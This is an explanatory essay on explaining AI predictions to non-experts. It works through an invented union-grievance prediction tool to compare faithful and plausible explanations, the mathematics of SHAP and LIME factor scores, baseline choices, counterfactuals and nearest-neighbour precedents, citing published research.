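# Explaining AI predictions to non-experts, and whether the stated reasons are the real ones

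## What a non-expert is shown, and what makes an explanation faithful

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for an AI system's outputs. The aim is older than modern machine learning. In the 1970s MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most predictive systems today have no such rules. A training procedure fits a model (a formula or program with adjustable numbers) to records of past cases, and the result may contain millions of numbers that no person chose. Lenders use models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and American courts use them to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again. Few of the judges, loan officers, borrowers and defendants who read these estimates could inspect the model even if its owner let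 them. They get a number with some reasons beside it, and software often produces those reasons in a separate step from the number.

A prediction is hard to use without the reasons behind it. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 child-welfare social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk model. The model estimated how likely the authorities were to remove a child from home within two years, and converted the estimate to a score from 1 to 20. A screening team had five to ten minutes per referral and spent much of that time weighing signs of danger against protective circumstances, such as a trusted adult in the child's life. The score alone did not show any of these factors. The researchers built five displays to accompany it and concluded that the most useful one for this work listed the factors in the case and how much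 each contributed to the score.

### An invented example: will this grievance succeed?

Consider an invented tool for a trade union. No union uses it, and its numbers come from no real data. A grievance is a formal complaint that an employer has broken the collective agreement. A steward is the union's workplace representative, who handles grievances, and a member is a worker the union represents. The tool predicts whether a grievance against a disciplinary measure will succeed, using four yes-or-no factors. (A factor is one piece of information about a case that a model takes as input; machine-learning papers say "feature".)

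| Factor | Weight if yes | This case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employer missed the disciplinary deadline | +1.2 | yes |
| Member has a prior written warning | −0.9 | yes |
| A witness statement supports the member | +0.7 | yes |
| The case is about attendance | −0.5 | no |
| Constant, the same in every case | −0.4 | |

The weights are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and positive log-odds mean a better than even chance. Models of this type, called logistic regressions, use this scale because contributions can be added together on it, whereas added probabilities could exceed 100%.

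For this case the sum is −0.4 + 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.6. Converting back gives 1/(1 + e^−0.6), or about 65%. A steward or member who opens the case might see some or all of the following:

- A confidence score, the probability the system attaches to its prediction: "65% likely to succeed."
- A list of factors: "Missed deadline, strongly in favour. Witness statement, in favour. Prior warning, against."
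- Similar past cases: "Three earlier grievances had the same four answers. Two succeeded and one failed."
- A line on what would change the prediction: "If the employer had met the deadline, the estimate would be 35%."
- A paragraph: "This grievance has a fair chance. The employer acted after the deadline in the agreement, and a co-worker's statement supports the member. An earlier written warning weakens the case."

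The factor list may include factor scores, numbers that show how far each factor pushed the prediction up or down from a baseline. The scores depend on which baseline the designer picks. The explanatory paragraph may be a narration, written by a large language model (a model that learns from text and answers in text) from another model's factor scores. It may also be a self-explanation, in which the language model makes the prediction itself and then gives its own account of why.

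Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the "what would change this" line in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000. Such a statement describes a counterfactual, a version of the case with one or more factors changed and everything else held constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but they add that several different counterfactuals may help a reader more than the single nearest one, since some factors can't be changed. The timing of the employer's letter, for example, is now fixed, but the steward can still act on the witness statement. Without it, the log-odds fall to −0.1 and the estimate to 48%, so the steward should make sure the witness will stand by it.

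Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual describes how the score depends on its inputs, which may not match how the world works. In a case with no witness, a vague statement from a co-worker who saw nothing would add the same 0.7 to this tool's sum, but it would probably do little to persuade an arbitrator.

### What the steward and the member need it for

The steward has to decide whether to pursue the case. American unions owe every worker in the unit a duty of fair representation. UMass' *Duty of Fair Representation* explains that a union may decline a grievance for any valid reason, but not arbitrarily or out of hostility to the worker. UE's *Duty of Fair Representation*, a guide from the United Electrical Workers, advises stewards to decide each next step with the grievance committee or chief steward, and says a union need not take a meritless grievance past the first step.

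The member has to decide whether to accept the union's decision. UE asks stewards to make sure the worker hears why the union is not taking the case further, with several stewards explaining the reasoning if necessary. *Breach of Duty of Fair Representation*, from MCO, an affiliate of the Service Employees International Union, requires the union to give the worker its reason, "simply stated", and calls for a written record of the objective reasons.

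So the steward reads the tool's reasons and may then repeat them to someone else as the union's. The teachers and doctors in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) also wanted information that would help them share a decision and the reasons for it with another person, such as a patient's spouse or children.

Wachter and colleagues say an explanation can aim to help the person affected understand a decision, contest it and learn how to get a different result. Suppose the member in the example never received the written warning. If the list of reasons includes the warning, she can dispute it, and removing it would raise the estimate from 65% to 82%. If the screen omitted the warning or showed something else in its place, she would have no reason to mention it.

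### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness concerns whether the reasons on the screen are the ones that produced the 65%. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), define the faithfulness of an explanation as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They add in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the prediction is correct.

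Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems whose explanations can be plausible without being faithful. In these systems, an extra component learns from explanations that people wrote and then generates its own text. Its training rewards text that resembles a human reason, and nothing ties that text to the model's calculation. If the grievance tool had such a component, it might write, "Eleven years of good service make this penalty look excessive." Many experienced representatives would agree, but length of service is not one of the tool's four factors, so it cannot have affected the estimate.

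An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, recounts the case of a model for estimating the risk of death from pneumonia, which gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because asthma patients had received more aggressive treatment and fewer of them died. The explanation "asthma lowered this patient's risk" would have matched the model but seemed absurd to any doctor. That absurdity would have been a useful warning, because a hospital that used the model for triage would have withheld the treatment that kept those patients alive. A designer who reworked the explanation until doctors found it convincing would have hidden the problem. This is one reason to take seriously the conclusion of *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that pursuing plausibility in AI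 explanations is an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation with high plausibility and low faithfulness may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and wrongly believes the accompanying reasons are the model's own. They argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, however carefully, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

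Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires a test, and researchers disagree about which one to use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting the model's answers to slightly different cases. The "eleven years" paragraph fails this test. A reader who trusted it would expect a lower estimate for a member with two years' service, but the tool would return 65% again. Passing one such test does not prove that an explanation is faithful, because every available test is a proxy with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

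Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model necessarily loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of cases.

### Reading the model, or explaining it afterwards

The invented tool mostly avoids this difficulty because its five numbers are the whole model, and a steward can reproduce the 65% with a pocket calculator. Lipton calls this property simulatability, meaning that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability is weaker and requires only that each part of the model make sense on its own. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, uses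 both terms and limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

A model can be opaque because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. The reasons for its predictions must then come from a post hoc explanation, which a separate step produces after the prediction. One common method is to send the opaque model many inputs, record the outputs, and fit a simple model that imitates them.

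The two arrangements can look identical on a screen. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) observe in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that a logistic regression can be either a directly readable model or an approximation to an opaque one. If the union's supplier ran a large neural network over the whole case file and then fitted the four weights to approximate it, the steward would see the same list, but the +1.2 for the missed deadline would describe the approximation rather than the network.

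Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this difference should decide which models people use. A post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, the original would be unnecessary. An imitation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes one case in ten, and even where the outputs agree, the two may use different factors. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race carried weight, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could use race to reproduce the scores of a model that never takes race as an input. She concludes that ProPublica's method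 could not show what COMPAS computes, though she does not claim to know that COMPAS is free of dependence on race.

Her remedy is to build readable models in the first place. I would accept the argument, with some caution about the word "readable", except that models with a simple form are often not readable.

Lipton argues that linear models and decision trees are not inherently readable, because with enough factors or branches they can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The Colorado risk model was a regression, but its developers trained it on 461 factors, and the screeners needed a purpose-built display to use it. A factor's weight can also change with the other factors in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Jacovi and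 Goldberg add that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified. They cite attention mechanisms, components of language models that many researchers had read as explanations until later work cast doubt on that reading.

Rudin says the usual objection to readable models, that they predict less well, is a myth for data in tables with meaningful columns. She reports that in her work on electrical grid failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Some recent results support her. In one comparison in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up separately learned curves for the factors, scored 0.8430, while four opaque models scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440.

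On other datasets, the gap between readable and opaque models can be very large. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets using macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each outcome category equal weight. Plain logistic regression, a readable model, scored close to XGBoost, a popular opaque one, on one dataset (0.701 against 0.716) but far below it on another (0.358 against 0.974). A decision tree, which is also readable, reached 0.932 on that second dataset, so much of the loss came from the choice of readable model. A union commissioning a real tool would have to fit both readable and opaque models to its own records and compare them.

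### Right, faithful, helpful

Phillips and colleagues distinguish between whether a decision is accurate, whether its explanation is accurate, and whether the intended reader can understand that explanation. For the grievance tool, the corresponding questions are whether the prediction is right, whether the explanation is faithful, and whether the explanation helps the reader decide.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether an estimate is accurate, since a prediction made with 65% probability should still fail in about 35 of 100 such cases. The way to check is to measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Good calibration is not evidence that the explanations are faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model may give a faithful explanation of an incorrect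 prediction. The same is true of simpler models. Suppose a clerk ticked "missed the deadline" by mistake, and the model gives 65% when the correct inputs would give 35%. A faithful list puts the missed deadline at the top, where a steward who knows the dates will catch the error, whereas the paragraph about eleven years of service would not reveal it.

An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Herrewijnen and colleagues nevertheless hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These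 claims can both be true because they concern different uses. The random highlights help a person decide when to accept the prediction, but they would mislead anyone who acted on their content, such as a steward who looks for a witness because the screen listed one.

A faithful explanation can also be useless. "Prior warning, −0.9 log-odds" is exact, but most members couldn't use it. Finding out which explanations help requires testing them with people. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish three kinds of evaluation: real tasks with real users, simplified tasks with people, and formal measures that involve no people.

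No explanation of a score covers everything a steward needs to know. Rudin notes that COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, that judges have to factor this in themselves, and that many may not know they have to. A short, readable list of inputs at least makes such gaps visible. In an example from UE's guide, Ralph skipped work the day before a holiday and wants his holiday pay. The stewards agree that the contract rules it out and that the pay claim will stop at the first step. They also suspect that Ralph's boss has been harassing him, and decide to pursue that instead. An accurate prediction about the pay claim, even with a faithful explanation, would not have included the suspected harassment.

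## What the mathematics of factor scores guarantees

The best-known method for computing factor scores is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. It adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. The proofs behind the rule concern how to divide a total, so they do not support a steward who reads a score as advice or as a fact about arbitrators.

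### Dividing the credit

Suppose the players join the group one at a time, and each gets credit for the rise in earnings on arrival. The credit depends on the order of arrival, so Shapley's rule averages it over every possible order. For a predictive model, the players are the factors and the earnings are the model's output. Write v(S) for the output when only the factors in a set S are known, and n for the number of factors. The Shapley value of factor i is then

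φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The second bracket is the rise when i arrives. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Suppose a rule outputs 1 if the employer missed the deadline and a witness supports the member, and 0 otherwise. If the missed deadline is added first, it contributes 0 and the witness then contributes 1. In the opposite order, the witness contributes 0 and the missed deadline contributes 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor a score of 0.5. A reader who saw "+0.5" beside the witness statement might expect it to raise the output even if the employer had met the deadline, but under this rule it would have no effect.

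Shapley values always sum to the difference between the model's output with all factors known and its output with none known. The changes in output as factors are added one at a time sum to this difference in any order, and averaging over orders preserves the sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, call this property local accuracy, meaning that the baseline plus all the scores equals the prediction. They also require missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a factor absent from the input scores 0. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a factor adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score cannot fall. According to their theorem, only one set of additive scores meets all three requirements.

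*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Amsterdam, gives a counterexample showing that the theorem needs a fourth condition, symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee had called redundant. The uniqueness proof is valid once symmetry is included. Symmetry requires equal scores for two factors that contribute equally in every combination. A rule that always adds the deadline first violates this condition. In the two-factor example, it would give the deadline a score of 0 and the witness a score of 1. Those scores add up and the rule is consistent, but it favours one of two interchangeable factors for no reason.

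For a given v(S), a designer who accepts the four conditions can divide the credit in only one way. The designer still has to choose how to define v(S), which means deciding what the model should output when a factor's value is missing.

### How SHAP and LIME compute scores

Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so SHAP software fills in the unknown factors with values from other cases, runs the model many times and averages the results. When every factor is unknown, the result is the average prediction, which serves as the baseline.

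LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a slightly older method, makes altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original case and penalising the use of many factors. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. They describe an imitation of the model being explained near one case, and the designer decides what counts as near.

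Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of fit can produce SHAP scores with the right weights. With four factors, each copy that keeps one or three of the original values gets a weight of 1/4, and each copy that keeps two gets 1/8. The copies that keep all or none get infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up exactly. LIME's usual weights are rules of thumb, so its coefficients need not add up to the prediction. The regression also saves computation, because an exact calculation has to go through every subset of the factors. The grievance tool's four factors have 16 subsets, but for a model with 461 factors, like the one the Colorado screeners used, the number of subsets has 139 digits.

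### One grievance, three baselines

If the software treats the factors as independent, a factor's SHAP score in a linear model is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. This shortcut applies to the grievance tool because the tool is linear in log-odds.

Suppose that in the union's past cases the employer missed the deadline 30% of the time, the member had a prior warning 40% of the time, a witness supported the member 50% of the time, and 20% of cases were about attendance. The average log-odds are −0.4 + 0.36 − 0.36 + 0.35 − 0.10 = −0.15. In the present case the missed deadline scores 1.2 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.84, the prior warning −0.54 and the witness statement +0.35. Attendance scores −0.5 × (0 − 0.2) = +0.10, a small point in the member's favour because her case is about something else. The four scores total +0.75, and −0.15 + 0.75 = 0.60, the log-odds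 behind the 65%. (Lundberg and Lee's printed formula for linear models gives the model's constant as the baseline. That must be a slip, because with −0.4 as the starting point the total would be 0.35.)

Now suppose the supplier compares a late employer only with other late employers, and the other averages stay the same. The average for the deadline becomes 1, the baseline rises to 0.69, and the missed deadline's score is 1.2 × (1 − 1) = 0. A third designer might use a fixed reference case in which every answer is "no".

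| | All past cases | Past cases with a missed deadline | A case with every answer "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | −0.15 (46%) | 0.69 (67%) | −0.40 (40%) |
| Missed deadline | +0.84 | 0 | +1.20 |
| Prior warning | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.90 |
| Witness statement | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.70 |
| Not about attendance | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0.60 (65%) | 0.60 (65%) | 0.60 (65%) |

Every column is correct for the same model and the same prediction. But the first column supports the sentence "better than average, mainly because the employer was late", and the second supports "slightly worse than average, mainly because of the prior warning". A member who reads the second sentence would not learn that the deadline matters. If a language model turns the scores into a paragraph, it starts from whichever column the designer picked.

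None of the columns is a natural choice. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that data in tables rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the scores. The scores can also vary by chance, because software often draws a limited background sample of past cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs with different samples can give different explanations for the same case and model. If a sample of ten grievances contained one missed deadline, the deadline would score +1.08; if it contained five, the deadline would score +0.60.

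*RelShap* (2026) describes the choice of reference data as having negligible impact, provided the candidate datasets follow the same distribution. That seems right. Replacing the union's training records with its full archive would barely move the averages, but restricting the comparison to late employers moves one of them from 0.3 to 1.

The way a designer records a factor can also change how important SHAP makes it look. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) show this for routine choices, such as grouping ages into bands or how race is encoded, and warn that someone could use such choices to hide discrimination.

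A supplier could fix the most serious part of the baseline problem by adding a few words to the screen, such as "compared with all past grievances". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish factor scores, on the principle that a score has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it. Stewards need the same information in a shorter checklist.

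### What would reverse the prediction

Counterfactuals of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed don't require comparison with an average case. For this grievance, the estimate is 65%. It would fall to 35% without the missed deadline and to 48% without the witness statement, and rise to 82% without the prior warning.

Either of two changes, made alone, would push the estimate below 50%. "The tool favours this case because the employer was late" and "The tool favours this case because there is a witness" are therefore both true, in the sense that the tool would not favour the case without that fact. This prediction has no single reason, so a screen with room for only one has to leave out another that is equally good by this test. The result also depends on the union's threshold. If the union pursued every case above 40%, only the missed deadline would make the difference.

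The scores and the counterfactuals are easy to confuse. A steward who saw +0.84 beside the missed deadline might subtract it from 0.60 to estimate the prediction without that factor, and would get 44%. The correct answer is 35%, because removing the factor takes away its full weight of 1.2, while the score measures only the distance from an average in which some employers are already late. The error is larger when the baseline is late employers, because the score is then 0 but removing the factor still lowers the member's predicted chance by 30 percentage points.

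### A zero for the factor that decides

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that SHAP scores can mislead even when they are computed exactly. One of their examples has two yes-or-no factors. If the first is "yes", the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is "no", the output is 1.5 when the second is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". When both are "yes", the first factor alone determines the output and the second is irrelevant.

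SHAP gives the opposite impression. With all four combinations equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Adding the first factor before the second raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. Adding the second factor before the first raises it to 1.25, and the first factor then lowers it to 1. The first factor's rise of 0.25 and fall of 0.25 cancel, so it scores 0 even though it decides the output, while the irrelevant second factor scores 0.25. The paper gives similar examples with continuous models.

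Their remedy keeps Shapley's formula but changes v(S), an approach the same three researchers had defended in *The Explanation Game* (2025). The new v(S) is 1 if fixing the factors in S guarantees the prediction whatever the other factors are, and 0 otherwise.

We can apply this to the grievance tool, taking the prediction to be "more likely than not to succeed". A missed deadline and a supporting witness together guarantee it, because even with a prior warning and an attendance case, the log-odds would be 0.1, or 52%. Any set of factors that guarantees the prediction must include both. The new scores are therefore 0.5 for the deadline, 0.5 for the witness and 0 for everything else, as in the two-factor rule at the start of this section. They match the counterfactuals on which factors can reverse the prediction. But the prior warning scores 0, even though a member who never received it would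 want to dispute it.

The objection that relevance and Shapley scores measure different things, and need not match, has some merit. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies with models in which a crucial factor scores 0 while an irrelevant one gets the largest score. Those cases rule out reading a SHAP score of 0 as "this did not matter", but they don't show that relevance is what every reader needs.

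The evidence on how often the two kinds of score differ in practice is less clear than the critics suggest. Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top few factors. They found "essentially no correlation", but their averages range from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers.

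### Factors that overlap

Real records often contain factors that nearly duplicate each other. Suppose the union's files also record whether the employer's letter has a late date stamp, and that it has one exactly when the deadline was missed. Training could then produce a model with a weight of 1.2 on the deadline and 0 on the stamp, or the reverse, or 0.6 on each. All three models make the same prediction for every case that can occur.

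The usual SHAP calculation fills in each unknown factor without regard to the known ones. Its scores follow the weights. The deadline gets +0.84 and the stamp 0 in the first model, the reverse in the second, and each gets +0.42 in the third. The calculation also runs the model on impossible cases, such as a missed deadline with an on-time date stamp. That does no harm in a linear model, but a more flexible one could give any output for these cases, since its training records included none like them.

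The other option is to fill in the unknown factors only from cases that match the known ones. Researchers call the resulting scores conditional and the usual kind interventional. Knowing the stamp now reveals the deadline, so the two factors share the credit at +0.42 each in all three models, even the first, which ignores the stamp. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the factors are independent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) observes that the shortcut for linear models applies to the interventional version. Interventional scores are more faithful for someone who wants to know what the model did with its inputs.

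Factor scores can still change when a supplier retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when factors overlap, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every factor in order. If two equally good models rank a pair of factors in opposite orders, a single fixed ranking must contradict one of them. The paper's example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 retrainings on the same data, either one could be the main factor about half the time, so the reason the lender gives a rejected applicant could change too.

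A preprint survey of 77 public datasets found this kind of instability in 68% of them. That figure concerns rankings of overall importance, so it isn't the share of individual explanations that would change.

They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which brings reversals below 1% and shows interchangeable factors as tied. But the averaged scores describe all 25 models, so unless the union also predicts with all 25, they are not the scores of the model that produced the 65%. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests scoring overlapping factors as a group. The steward's screen would then show one line, "late discipline, +0.84", which would be the same for all three models above.

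### Reading a score as advice

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive score can be useless for judging whether more of the factor would raise the prediction, although many people use it for that.

Suppose a tool uses only one factor, the number of days by which the employer missed the deadline. Because the scores have to add up, that factor's score must equal the prediction minus the average prediction. The score could be +1 whether the output is rising at this point, so that another day of lateness would help the member, or has peaked and is falling. The score only compares this case with the average prediction, so it doesn't show how a small change in lateness would affect the output.

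The theorem extends this to any method, such as SHAP, that is complete (the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline) and linear (if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per factor, each factor gets the score its own function would get alone). If the class of models is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, any score can occur with any behaviour near the case. A reader who has only the scores therefore cannot be sure of doing better than guessing whether raising a factor would raise the output. Even for a very simple family of curves, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

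Trained models might be better behaved than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then tested whether each explanation method could predict, for individual cases, if raising a factor would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to the factor at all. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the model's local slope did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

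The theorem limits what a reader can infer from scores that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Other papers sometimes cite it as proving more than that. Caraker and colleagues describe it as showing that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

It also has exemptions, including linear models. There the inference works: dividing the deadline's +0.84 by its distance from the average, 0.7, gives back the weight of 1.2. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that for smooth models, under some further conditions, scores that add up, respect linearity and give 0 to unused factors equal the linear formula plus an error. The maximum size of that error grows with how sharply the model curves. They consider the requirement to add up too restrictive and would drop it, but without it a steward could no longer check the list against the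 prediction.

To find out what would happen if a factor changed, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing it and running the model again. For a model with ten factors and a limit on how steeply its output can change, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the factors that matter, with no false alarms. But the grievance tool has only 16 possible inputs, so its supplier could print every answer on one page.

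### Conflicting and rigged explanations

Suppose the union's supplier ran several methods on this case. LIME, fitted to the log-odds without a penalty, would return the weights themselves: 1.2 for the deadline, −0.9 for the warning and 0.7 for the witness. SHAP would return one of the columns in the table, and the logic-based scores would be 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0. None of these results is a mistake. Sarpong and Commey say the methods rest on different assumptions, so asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually the wrong question.

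In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. They can at least see the conflict, whereas a steward sees only one list, chosen by someone else. A supplier who wanted to play down a factor could try several defensible methods and keep the one that ranks it lowest.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows that someone can deliberately build a heavily biased model whose LIME and SHAP scores hide the bias. So if the owner of a secret model provides a list of factors that shows no bias, the list is only weak evidence that the model is fair.

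### Effects on the model and effects in the world

A factor can change the tool's output but may not change an arbitrator's decision, and the vocabulary makes it easy to confuse the two effects. The "intervention" in interventional SHAP changes the model's input and nothing in the workplace. Sarpong and Commey define a causal effect as requiring an intervention from outside. They say most scoring methods measure associations relative to some reference data, and that treating the results as causal is a major source of misinterpretation.

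The weight of 1.2 for a missed deadline could reflect either of two things. Arbitrators may punish lateness, or employers who miss deadlines may also keep poor records and have lost those past cases because they couldn't document the misconduct. Both explanations fit the same data and produce the same score of +0.84, but they call for different preparation. If the second is right, the steward should ask for the employer's records, and an argument about dates alone might fail. No factor score can show which explanation is right. To find out, the steward would have to read some of the old decisions, or compare late employers who kept good records with those who kept poor ones.

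### Explaining an opaque model or replacing it

These results bear on Rudin's argument, part of her case for readable models, that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. The argument applies directly to LIME, which fits an imitation of the model. It applies less well to Shapley values, because an exactly computed score is a true statement about an average. But readers can be misled if they use that average to predict what the model would do in a particular changed case, and a typical screen has no warning against this.

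The standard reply is that simple models can be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee agree that a simple model is its own best explanation, but say that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often too complex even for experts to interpret. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) likewise says post hoc methods are appealing because they work with any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy. Rudin disputes that accuracy requires complex models for data in tables, and the comparisons in the previous section gave mixed results. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that these explanations are valuable to doctors, but acknowledges many criticisms, including a study's finding that such methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models.

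The work on counterfactuals offers a better reply. Anyone who can run an opaque model can change an input and see exactly how the estimate changes. If the witness may withdraw, the steward can change that entry and read off the new estimate, whether it comes from a neural network or five printed weights. She therefore loses very little by not having the readable model Rudin favors, as long as she knows what to test and the supplier lets her test it. The readable model's advantage is that it also shows her effects she would not have thought to test. The weights show her that any grievance about attendance loses half a point of log-odds, and she can ask the union why before the next one arrives.

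## When similar past cases are the reason for a prediction

A steward may find past grievances easier to use than factor scores. When the screen lists three earlier grievances, how much they explain the prediction depends on how the software works. It may have calculated the prediction by counting the outcomes of similar cases as votes. A separate model may have made the prediction before a search found the cases. Or a language model may have read the cases and cited them in its answer. With voting, the steward knows that the cases determined the number. Otherwise, someone has to test whether they had any effect.

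### Letting the nearest cases vote

A nearest-neighbour method stores past cases and learns no weights. For a new case, it measures the distance to every stored case, keeps the k nearest, and outputs the share of them that succeeded. The designer chooses k and how to measure distance. With yes-or-no factors, the simplest distance is the number of factors on which two cases differ.

Suppose the present case has a missed deadline, a prior warning and a supporting witness, and is not about attendance. Suppose also that the union's file contains seven grievances that differ from it by at most one answer.

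| Past grievance | Difference from the present case | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | None | Succeeded |
| B | None | Succeeded |
| C | None | Failed |
| D | No witness | Succeeded |
| E | Employer met the deadline | Failed |
| F | About attendance | Failed |
| G | About attendance | Failed |

With k = 5, the software takes A, B and C, and the other four cases tie for the two remaining places. If it breaks ties by choosing the most recent cases, and those are D and E, then three of the five neighbours succeeded and the prediction is 60%.

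Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With three successes in five, the 95% Wilson interval, a range for the underlying success rate that suits small samples, runs from about 23% to 88%. With 30 successes among 50 neighbours, it would run from 46% to 72%, but the fiftieth-nearest case would probably resemble the member's much less than the fifth-nearest does. The interval also assumes that the neighbours are independent and have the same chance of success, which is only roughly true.

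The designer's choices can reverse the advice. With k = 3 the prediction is 67%, and with k = 7 it is 43%. Suppose the designer keeps k = 5 but scales each difference by the size of the tool's weight for that factor, so that a difference in attendance adds 0.5 to the distance, a missing witness 0.7 and a met deadline 1.2. F and G then replace D and E among the five nearest cases, and the prediction falls to 40%. The designer should choose between settings by testing several on past cases held back from the file.

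Whatever the settings, the cases on the screen are the ones used to make the prediction. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) adds that inspecting the neighbours behind wrong predictions often suggests a better distance or better factors. For example, a steward who saw F and G could object that they are attendance cases, a different kind of dispute.

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) notes that researchers traditionally call these models "self-interpretable" for this reason, but it still looks for explanations based on factors. One kind is a set of factors that guarantees the prediction, as in the logic-based scores of Létoffé and colleagues. Such explanations are useful when each record has hundreds of factors, because a reader given five complete records can't easily see what makes them similar.

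### Arguing from precedent

Counting differences ignores which side each difference favours. Case D had no witness, so the count ranks it as less relevant than A. But if a grievance succeeded with a missed deadline, a prior warning and no witness, an otherwise identical one with a witness should also succeed. Lawyers call this an a fortiori argument, and it makes D a stronger precedent for the member than the count suggests.

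Researchers in AI and law have built systems around this kind of argument since the 1980s. HYPO, an early system, compared cases by their factual differences. Its successor, CATO, described each case as a set of factors, a term with a narrower meaning here than a model's inputs. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) defines a CATO factor as a "defeasible, stereotypical fact pattern that favors one side", so which side a factor favors is part of its definition. CATO had thirteen factors for each side.

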